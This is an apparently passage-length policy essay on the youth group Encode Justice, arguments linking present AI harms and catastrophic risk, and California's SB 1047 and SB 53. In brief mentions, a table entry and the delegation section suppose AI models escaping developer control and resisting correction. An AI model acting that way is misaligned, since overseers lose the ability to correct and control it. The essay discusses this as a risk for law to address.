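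The more practical finding for campaigners may be that people already care more about the nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. If so, a group that wants public support for a catastrophic-risk bill has a self-interested reason to keep working on present harms.

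### Legislative time and political capital

California's 2024 session is a better test of whether legislators run out of time. The session began with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration in August. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) announced that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. Those bills dealt with deepfakes, watermarks, misinformation and the protection of children and workers. AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, failed that year, but the legislature had found time for present harms while it debated catastrophic risk.

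Nobody knows how many such bills would have passed without SB 1047. Those bills may also have crowded out SB 1047, because a governor who has just signed 17 AI bills can veto another without seeming idle. Revanur and the actor Jason George may have worried about this. In an opinion article published on Encode's website before the veto, they praised two bills Newsom had signed to protect performers' digital likenesses, but wrote that these were "not designed to prevent the very serious risks" that SB 1047 addressed.

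Political capital is the goodwill and credibility that a group or a legislator can use up in a fight. The no-trade-off argument is weakest here, because a bill's sponsors take part in the fight over it, and Encode is small. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that politics is "really all about sequencing" and that a group can make things worse by being "too aggressive too soon". She thought SB 1047 might have had some of that effect. If one catastrophic-risk bill can make the next one harder to pass, it can presumably also make it harder for its sponsors to make progress on other subjects. Encode's list of recent wins doesn't include biased algorithms, which is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

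A group can also gain political capital by working on several issues. Revanur credited a broad alliance, including mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, with holding off a federal ban on state AI laws. Many of these allies had got involved in AI policy because of present harms. But she also said it is much easier to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. The alliance is good evidence that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risk can help each other defend state AI laws, but weaker evidence that the allies would spend their own political capital on a bill about bioweapons.

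### The social media precedent

Gandhi's second argument drew on Congress's record of regulating technology. In 2024 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on data privacy, harm from social media or net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). Gandhi counted the TikTok ban as the only exception. Young people had warned about an unchecked industry for years, and Gandhi wanted lawmakers to act on AI "before the harms have occurred".

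1. Lawmakers left social media largely unregulated until its harms were widespread.
2. By then the platforms were so well established that the harms were hard to undo.
3. AI could follow the same course, with more at stake.
4. Therefore lawmakers should regulate AI before the worst happens.

The argument uses a present harm as evidence about how to handle a future one. Revanur and George made the point most directly when they said that by the time people understood the harms of social media, "it was too late".

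Studies have linked heavy use of social media to anxiety and depression. But according to a 2023 Washington Post article, also on Encode's website, the American Psychological Association and the US Surgeon General had both found a more complex picture, with some benefits for young users. That affects how large a mistake lawmakers made by delaying. A more serious objection comes from Revanur's complaint in a TIME profile that lawmakers took decades to act "even after the impacts on youth" were well documented. If the failure was to ignore documented harm, the lesson is to act quickly on evidence, which was close to what SB 1047's opponents in Congress wanted.

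Representative Zoe Lofgren had made the case in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and she thought the tests and standards behind the bill were too immature. In a later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) instead proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to build weapons.

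Gandhi replied that waiting for perfect information "simply does not hold water". SB 1047 required only reasonable care in testing models and limiting the dangers, which leading companies had already promised the White House. Gandhi also pointed to warning signs, including a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with basic web-hacking abilities. The reply is strongest for the largest harms, because lawmakers who wait for proof that an AI model can help cause a mass-casualty attack may not get it until one happens. But that argument rests on the size of the loss and doesn't depend on what happened with social media. The social media precedent explains why young activists distrusted promises to act later, but it is weaker evidence that they were right about AI.

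The evidence about AI has also changed since 2024. Revanur said in 2026 that the announcement of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had created a broad sense that AI was "a big deal", with most of the concern about cyberattacks. She was less hopeful that the federal government would act before a crisis. In her experience, it responds to crises and then focuses too much on the kind it has just had. She thought many advocates expected a "warning shot" to finally make it act, and she hoped they were wrong. If they are right, the delay over social media was normal for a legislature, and an appeal to avoid repeating it may not achieve much.

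### The generational stake

Revanur told the South China Morning Post in 2024 that world leaders had "a particular duty to us" because "we're the generation that's actually going to inherit the impacts of these technologies". Her argument is that the people who will live longest with a decision deserve special weight in it, and young people will live longest with decisions about AI, so governments should protect their interests and give them a say. Gandhi made the same argument for SB 1047 in the CalMatters piece *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, and warned of a future in which AI's harms fall mostly on "vulnerable groups and young people like me".

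The inheritance argument applies to both present harms and catastrophic risk. A 20-year-old who expects to live to 80 would lose sixty years in a fatal catastrophe, while a 60-year-old would lose twenty. The younger person also has a whole career ahead in which an algorithm may read job applications. Revanur sometimes also claimed that young people have "the credential of lived experience" because they grew up with the technology. That claim works well for deepfakes, chatbots and social media, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The case about catastrophic risk therefore has to rest on inheritance alone, and that argument applies even more strongly to people not yet born.

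A harder problem is that the argument for listening to young people does not establish what they want. Encode Justice had about a thousand members when Revanur and colleagues wrote in *AI 2030* that it "represents millions of young people across the globe". Young people disagree about technology laws as much as anyone. Sarah Philips, a 25-year-old organiser at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told the Washington Post in 2023 that their views were not a "monolith". Her group was working with hundreds of young activists against child-safety bills that other youth groups supported. The activists feared the bills would increase surveillance, especially of young LGBT people.

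Revanur had some answers to this. She said in an interview on Encode's website that the group ran workshops in school and college classrooms and asked students how they felt about AI. She also acknowledged that in some countries basic internet access was a more pressing issue. By 2026 she had largely given up the claim to represent a generation. She told 80,000 Hours that it was "almost impossible" to be "the voice of the people" on AI because views were so varied and often half-formed, and that Encode now preferred to let groups with settled views speak for themselves. The remaining claim to be heard is fair, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether to start with deepfakes or bioweapons.

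### A common cause

Another argument is that AI developers profit from their products but often don't pay for the damage. This lack of accountability lets them release a chatbot that harms children, and it could also let them release a model that helps someone make a weapon. A law that holds them accountable would therefore address a cause of both harms. Revanur said that companies talk to civil society groups in private and advertise their cooperation, but "aren't really walking the walk". In a CalMatters article, Gandhi accused Google and Meta of making "grand promises about AI safety" and then lobbying against a bill that would have put those promises into law.

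The argument fits some harms much better than others. Encode first campaigned against a law that a governor had signed and courts would have carried out, so the state was the authority behind the biased scores. A rule that makes OpenAI or Google more careful does not help a defendant held in jail because of a county's points table. The argument is more convincing for deepfakes and chatbots, where the company that causes a present harm may also be training a frontier model.

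People who want AI companies held accountable may still think that catastrophe is a poor argument for accountability. Meredith Whittaker, in Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023), described the rush into AI as a continuation of Big Tech's long attack on people's rights, including its underpayment of the workers who label data, but saw the talk of existential threats as an attempt to divert attention from all this. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said that they took long-term risks seriously but thought that extreme positions about superintelligence undermined effective governance.

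The companies' response to SB 1047 is the best reply to Whittaker. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought the bill, according to The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, whereas one might expect them to welcome a bill based on fear of catastrophe if that fear served their interests. Wiener said that some of the companies opposing his bill also opposed bills on present harms, as the common-cause argument predicts. This evidence is limited, since a company can enjoy the prestige of building something dangerous and still dislike legal duties. Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that a law covering only a few large firms would give those firms a chance to influence the regulator and protect their position. SB 1047's supporters saw the narrow coverage as a way to spare start-ups.

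*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some ethics researchers would find it easier to cooperate with safety advocates if the advocates admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Gandhi made no such admission, and even cited warnings from AI business leaders as a reason to support the bill.

### Common tools

The 2023 letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute ended its case for regulating present and future risks with "AI licensing presents an opportunity to do both". The same argument applies to audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Outsiders need to know what a system does before they can regulate it, and these tools help them find out, whatever the harm. A government that builds them for one kind of harm is therefore better prepared for the other. TIME reported a similar view from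 Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher who saw occasional trade-offs between the two issues but also many common solutions.

Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, unintentionally gave this argument some of its best support. They thought the bill concentrated on speculative misuse, yet they backed its whistleblower provisions and welcomed its new public reporting requirements. Their position suggests that people who disagree about which harms matter can still agree on some of the measures. Encode has kept this approach. Its website includes a quotation in favor of "transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting" as measures that make AI safer without restricting it much more.

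The trouble is that a tool finds what its users look for, and the same name can cover quite different work:

| Tool | Against present harms | Against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Compare a system's decisions by race, gender and income | Check whether a developer follows its safety framework |
| Incident report | Record a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match | Record a model's escape from its developer's control |
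| Whistleblower protection | Protect an employee who reports a biased hiring tool | Protect an employee who reports a skipped weapons test |

An audit of a company's plan for managing bioweapons risk doesn't show whether its model discriminates. An audit for discrimination needs statisticians with data on real decisions, while an audit of the bioweapons plan may need biologists and security experts. Legislators can also narrow the tools further. During the passage of SB 53, they limited some incident reports to events that had caused harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

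The American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and others raised the same difficulty in March 2024, when they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new federal AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), they wanted the institute to keep a broad view of "AI safety" that included every kind of algorithmic harm, and not to let emerging concerns overshadow known ones. They assumed that one institution could address both, but might not do so without pressure.

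Encode's better reply is about institutions. Revanur said the main benefit of the California and New York laws was that the states were building "regulatory capacity", rather than the safety plans, which many companies already wrote voluntarily. An office that has learned to read technical reports and question AI companies could later take on discrimination if legislators passed another law giving it the authority and staff. Revanur was thinking of a fast response to advanced AI, so the benefit for present harms is an inference from her argument and not something she promised.

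### Delegation

The last argument is the most ambitious, because it treats biased courtroom software and loss of control over advanced AI as stages of one process. Revanur's phrase for the process was that society would "gradually hand over the keys in scary and far-reaching ways". The steps are these:

1. People hand decisions to software because it is quick and cheap.
2. As they come to rely on it, they check its decisions less and find it harder to take them back.
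3. Courts that defer to risk scores are an early case, and a society that depends on advanced AI would be a late one.
4. Therefore the habits and laws that keep people in charge of simple systems also help prevent the loss of control over powerful ones.

Revanur raised both present harms and catastrophic risk in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She described algorithms that evaluate defendants and screen job applicants, and said that people could soon "lose meaningful human control of AI systems".

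The objection is that "losing control" means two things here. A judge who defers to a risk score can take that authority back at the next hearing. Nothing in the score prevents this, and in 2020 California's voters decided in an ordinary ballot against making such tools compulsory. Safety researchers worry about a system that acts against its developers' wishes and resists correction, and such a system could emerge inside a company before any court or ministry had delegated a decision to it. The failures also differ, since one involves weak software and the other powerful software. Revanur's own fear moved from the first to the second, which suggests that she saw the continuity more clearly afterwards than at the time.

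Describing the two cases alike is also risky. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may exaggerate the independence of AI systems and so hide the human decisions behind them. People chose to buy the risk tool and set its thresholds, and they may escape blame if activists talk about courts "losing control" to an algorithm. The original campaign aimed to hold those people responsible.

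Military AI is the best example for those who argue that present harms and catastrophic risk are connected, because it lies between the two. Revanur and colleagues pointed out in *AI 2030* that armies were preparing to use autonomous systems at every stage of an attack, not only for the final decision to fire. A commander who approves a strike may then be choosing from targets that software found and ranked, with little time to check them. The commander still has formal authority and the software isn't trying to take it, but human control has weakened at each step. If a more capable system with aims of its own took over the same role, people would already have given it much of the access it needed. Weakening human control in this way can therefore make losing control to such a system more likely, though either could happen without the other.

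Delegation is therefore a reason to watch the same institutions for both problems, but not to keep AI out of them in every case. In 2026 Revanur worried that the executive branch would understand powerful AI long before Congress and the courts did, which would upset the balance of power between them. One remedy she was "really excited about" was getting legislators and judges to adopt AI faster. Her group began by opposing algorithms in court, but she had come to think that courts could also be in danger from using too little AI. This does not contradict her campaign against Proposition 25, because she didn't propose that software should decide cases.

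## Co-sponsoring SB 1047 in California

Encode Justice had its first chance to turn these arguments into state law on frontier models in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047. Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill addressed catastrophic risk, but the group and some of its allies often argued for it in terms of fairness and corporate power.

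### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered developers who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who trained such a model further using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Wiener told senators in April that no existing model was large enough to be covered.

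Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
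- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The legislature did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible for harm from a model that repeated what was in a chemistry textbook.

The central duty was to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law. A developer could be liable for harm its model did if it had skipped precautions that a careful company would take, but not just because the harm occurred. Courts would consider how good the developer's safety framework was, whether it had been followed, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The developer had to write the framework before training and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and anything that endangered the public. Before release, the developer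 had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

Developers also had to be able to shut a model down quickly. This worried programmers who share models freely, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The final text covered only copies under the developer's control. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could report violations to the state without retaliation. They could also report dangerous models that were too small to be covered by the bill's other rules.

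The bill made the Attorney General responsible for seeking penalties, which could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for later ones. For the smallest model covered, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

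CalCompute, the computing cluster proposed in the bill, was the part closest to Encode's older concerns. A consortium would plan the cluster to support AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but only if a later state budget funded the work.

### How the bill changed

The bill that senators considered in April was stricter in most respects, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains in detail the large rewrite that followed in June.

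| Provision | March version | June rewrite | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or similar in performance | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for further training |
| Standard for developers | Rule out hazardous capabilities, under penalty of perjury, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
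| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board; developers report to the Attorney General |
| Outside audits | Optional accreditation | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026; no certificate needed |
| Pricing of models and computing power | Public prices, no unfair discrimination | The same | No rule |
| CalCompute | State creates it | State creates it | Consortium plans it, if funded |

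Some changes fixed real faults in the bill. An earlier version let developers escape most duties if they could vouch for a model's safety before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

The bill also lost its pricing rules, which would have stopped large companies from giving favoured customers better terms and were unrelated to bioweapons. Without those rules, and with CalCompute reduced to a plan, the final bill did less to address economic power than the version Encode had first endorsed.

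### What the three co-sponsors brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contributed technical knowledge and argued that AI posed catastrophic risks. Its letter to the Senate committee cited the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its lawyer Nathan Calvin, who later became Encode's general counsel, told senators about possible cyberattacks and new biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

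Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. The group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and models that smaller companies needed, and it pushed for the pricing rules.

Encode Justice brought young people, and later actors, to the campaign. The Senate committee's list of the bill's supporters that spring also included student groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment. Both came from the AI safety community, so Encode was unusual among the bill's young supporters because it had started by working on AI's present harms.

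### Revanur's testimony

Revanur, then 19, testified on 2 April before the Senate Judiciary Committee, where each side had two main witnesses with two minutes each (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). She introduced Encode Justice as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI". Starting with social media, she said she had seen her peers grow addicted to screens and "be nudged to suicide". As examples of newer AI, she cited two OpenAI systems, one that made realistic video and one that copied voices. She feared that "the risks of severe harm could be compounding" and complained that a handful of companies were reshaping her generation's future without its consent. She also wanted CalCompute to give young innovators a chance to compete.

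She didn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or biased algorithms. Calvin covered the first two, and the two co-sponsors may have divided the work that way. Her examples matched the bill poorly because it would not have stopped anyone from making a fake video.

Two senators responded to what she said. Roger Niello, a Republican, thought the bill needed too much work to support, but he was struck by her line that "all eyes are on California" and gave it as a reason for not voting no. María Elena Durazo, a Democrat, praised the first witness, apparently Revanur, for talking about equity. Durazo then asked Wiener to make the bill much more specific about equity, since millions of Californians still had no internet connection.

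Wiener answered by pointing to CalCompute, the pricing rules, whistleblower protection and another legislator's bill on algorithmic discrimination. Revanur had used the language of equity to get Encode's older concerns heard, but by the end of August the discrimination bill had failed, the pricing rules had been dropped and CalCompute was only a plan.

On 18 June she testified again, before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this time without the social media story. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she concentrated on the companies, which she accused of racing to release more powerful models while consumers and the public bore the risks. She said that industry "cannot be blindly trusted to self-regulate" and called the campaign against the bill "destructive fearmongering". She argued that companies had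 already made similar promises voluntarily, so lawmakers should make them binding.

She also praised the bill for clarifying developers' duty of care "by building upon existing tort law", the law under which people sue for damage. At that stage, she presented liability as an advantage. The vivid warnings about catastrophe again came from another co-sponsor's witness, Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who spoke of a wrecked power grid and a new pandemic.

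Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, gave the committee an estimate of what it would cost developers. He said that safety tests took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That is at most a few per cent of the training cost of a $100 million model. The estimate excludes the cost of a lawsuit, which Wiener thought was what opponents really feared.

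### Letters and articles

Encode's letter to the Senate committee was quite unlike Revanur's testimony. In the passage the committee quoted, Encode wrote only about testing, protection from hackers, limits on dangerous abilities and monitoring after release. The passage mentioned national security but not equity. The table compares this letter with Encode's other contributions, including two opinion articles from the previous section.

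| Contribution | Justice and present harms | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Senate committee | None | Testing, cybersecurity, monitoring, shutdown |
| Testimony, 2 April | Social media, lack of consent, CalCompute | "Severe harm", unspecified |
| Testimony, 18 June | Costs to the public, corporate power, CalCompute | "Large-scale risks", unspecified |
| Gandhi's CalMatters article | Harm to "vulnerable groups" and the young | Companies' promises on AI safety |
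| Article by Revanur and Jason George | Social media as a precedent | "Very serious risks" |
| Statement on the veto | Costs that young people would inherit | Financial disruption, blackouts, biological weapons |

Encode seems to have chosen its arguments to suit the audience. It gave committee staff a technical summary, but told legislators and newspaper readers more about unfairness and the power of companies. The group did not argue in any of these texts that SB 1047 would reduce discrimination, and in August Gandhi told House Democrats that it would do nothing about deepfakes. The justice arguments were mostly about who decides and who pays, which is roughly what a liability law changes.

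### The actors

SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television performers, had gone on strike in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI. In its letter to Newsom about SB 1047, the union wrote that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. The letter, quoted in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), called the bill "a measured first step".

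On 24 September, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry published their own letter. They put catastrophe first, writing that grave threats from AI were no longer just "the stuff of science fiction". They thanked Newsom for signing two bills that protected artists, then asked him to sign SB 1047 because it was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The Verge reported that the signatories included the union's president, Fran Drescher, and 12 members of its national board.

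It is unclear how much Encode did to win the actors' support. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members to support the bill. Revanur also co-wrote an article with Jason George, who sat on the union's national board, which fits Ball's account. But the actors had other links to AI safety. One signatory, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, was a long-standing effective altruist (part of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and often prioritizes AI risk). The Los Angeles Times report on the letter doesn't mention Encode.

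Ball wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some even dismissed it, and that they supported the bill out of a general dislike of AI. That may be true of some of them, and the union's own letter gives his claim some support, since SB 1047 would not have protected anyone's likeness. But a performer whose face a company has copied without consent has a sensible reason to doubt that AI companies will police themselves. That doubt is relevant to a law on safety testing, even if the performer has no view on bioweapons. If Encode's common-cause argument is right, we should expect alliances of this kind.

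The wider coalition had changed too. The supporters listed in the spring were mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms, along with one labour organisation, the iron workers. By September, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had also gained the support of several large unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office that month. The new supporters did not necessarily share the safety community's fears.

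### Votes and polls

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the final text the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Astral Codex Ten gives the final totals as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also lists 48 votes in favour in the Assembly. By either count the bill passed comfortably, but the Assembly vote fell short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Opposition in the Senate grew even as Wiener weakened the bill, probably because the industry's campaign had grown too.

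Polls also favoured the bill, but the margin depended on the question. Astral Codex Ten accuses opponents of publishing a poll with a loaded question that stressed damage to innovation and new bureaucracy. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a neutral wording, and 62% of Californians backed the bill and 25% opposed it. The co-sponsors cited a higher figure, 77% of California voters, but their release names neither the pollster nor the question. The 62% figure is more trustworthy because both sides helped write the question. Even so, respondents who had barely heard of the bill may not have held their opinions firmly.

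### The veto

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in September that SB 1047 was the rare sort of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". His *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate (Newsom, 2024) gave more principled reasons. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would burden even basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

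Newsom's point about small models is stronger than the bill's supporters acknowledged. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the bill's computing threshold, but not its $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly committee had noted that the legislature might need to act if dangerous models became cheaper. The March version would have covered smaller models that performed as well as the large ones. Wiener later narrowed the bill to reassure smaller developers, and Newsom criticized it for being narrow.

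His point about use is closer to what Encode had fought for in 2020. A law based on critical decisions would cover a points table that helps decide who stays in jail. But such a law is a weak defence against catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten objects that a terrorist who adapts a model to make weapons won't obey a rule about high-risk uses, so regulators can reach only the company that built the model.

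Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that California might have to act alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced the same day that experts would help the state with AI policy. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

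The co-sponsors and Wiener responded together the same day. Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed it on the technology industry's power.

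Gandhi, speaking for Encode Justice, warned that young people would "inherit a world bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way". He then said of innovation and safety, "We don't have to choose when we deserve both." A month earlier, he had made nearly the same argument about short-term and long-term risks. Encode's shift towards arguing about innovation, evident in its 2025 press release, had therefore begun by the day of the veto.

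### Was the campaign worth losing?

Revanur later claimed that the failed campaign prepared the ground for SB 53 and that talk of liability had come too early. Decent evidence supports the first claim. Newsom had committed in writing to some kind of safety law, which made a second veto harder to justify. Wiener returned with a new bill the next year, and two of the three co-sponsors, including Encode, joined him again. In the TIME article *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, the actor Mark Ruffalo called on activists to assemble and promised that supporters would "fight in greater numbers" next time.

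But SB 53 might have passed even if SB 1047 had not failed first. In April 2024 Senator Dave Min, who voted for SB 1047, urged Wiener to consider a stripped-down version limited to what the state could do well. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. If the sponsors had started with a narrower bill, they might have had a law a year earlier. However, Newsom may have found a modest bill reasonable only because he had seen the more ambitious one.

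The claim about liability is harder to judge. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the fundamental objection "really boils down to the liability piece". He argued that the bill created a much narrower risk than existing law, which already let anyone harmed by a model sue. That was true, but when a member asked whether the bill would stop lawsuits under existing law, Wiener said no. Companies would have faced the new liability on top of the old, so their alarm was predictable.

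Newsom, however, did not mention liability in his veto message, and even asked for "severe consequences for bad actors". If his stated reasons were the real ones, dropping liability would not have saved the bill. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also singled out large developers, so his objection to focusing on the biggest models cannot have been decisive. That makes Revanur's explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because SB 53 also left out other demanding parts of SB 1047, any of which could have made the difference.

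## SB 53: what the co-sponsors gave up and what they kept

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 started as a modest measure about whistleblowers. Over the summer it grew into a bill on AI companies' safety plans, and in September it lost several of its strictest provisions.

### The bill that the Senate passed

The March 2025 version of SB 53 had two parts, both familiar from SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the first protected employees who warned the authorities about a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It applied only to developers who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. The second set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. To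 show why the cluster was needed, the committee cited a report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

The three co-sponsors argued that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. This version of the bill did not require companies to publish a safety framework or report accidents to the state. The committee received no timely opposition and approved the bill 13 to 0. Roger Niello, the Republican who had declined to support SB 1047 in the same committee a year earlier, voted yes.

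The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for the law Newsom signed, because most of the law's duties were not yet in the bill.

### The expert report and the July amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on the most capable models. They were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended "trust but verify", in which companies would go on managing their own risks but would have to show outsiders how they did it. The report did not endorse any bill. The group compared AI companies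 with the tobacco industry, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it.

The report recommended third-party assessments, wider protection for whistleblowers and publishing information about risks. It also recommended that developers report accidents to the state and that users be able to do the same. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's view that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since its March draft.

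Wiener announced amendments on 9 July that put much of this into SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes the amended bill. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a safety framework, publish its risk assessments when it released a new model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

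The committee then made the bill tougher. It added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to have that ability. To spare start-ups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It approved this version, the most demanding of the year, by 10 votes to 0.

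### The September concessions

The next big rewrite came on 5 September, a week before the deadline for passing bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its 11 September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which has the same title as the July analysis. The committee explained that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

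| Provision | After the July hearing | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| New whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Only employees who handle serious safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
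| Loss of control that developers must report | Caused death, injury or financial damage | Caused death or injury |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney General | Legislature, after yearly advice from the technology department |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum penalty equals 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest companies it is trivial. Business groups still called it excessive for "a possible paperwork error". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also sets fines only for large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report and disclose incidents, but the law doesn't fine it for failing to do so.

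Audits were probably the most important loss. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they had been "very central to the bill originally". The signed law makes a large developer follow its own safety framework, but without an auditor the state depends mostly on the company and its staff to find out whether it does. (Illinois has since passed an audit requirement.)

That made whistleblowers more important just as legislators cut back their protection. The committee noted that the bill would no longer cover outside auditors and "red-teamers", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who was eligible. An employee outside the safety team can still use older labour law to report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself. But the older law does not cover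 an employee in, say, the sales department who reports a danger that breaks no law. The expert report had pointed to this gap, and SB 53 closes it only for people whose job is safety.

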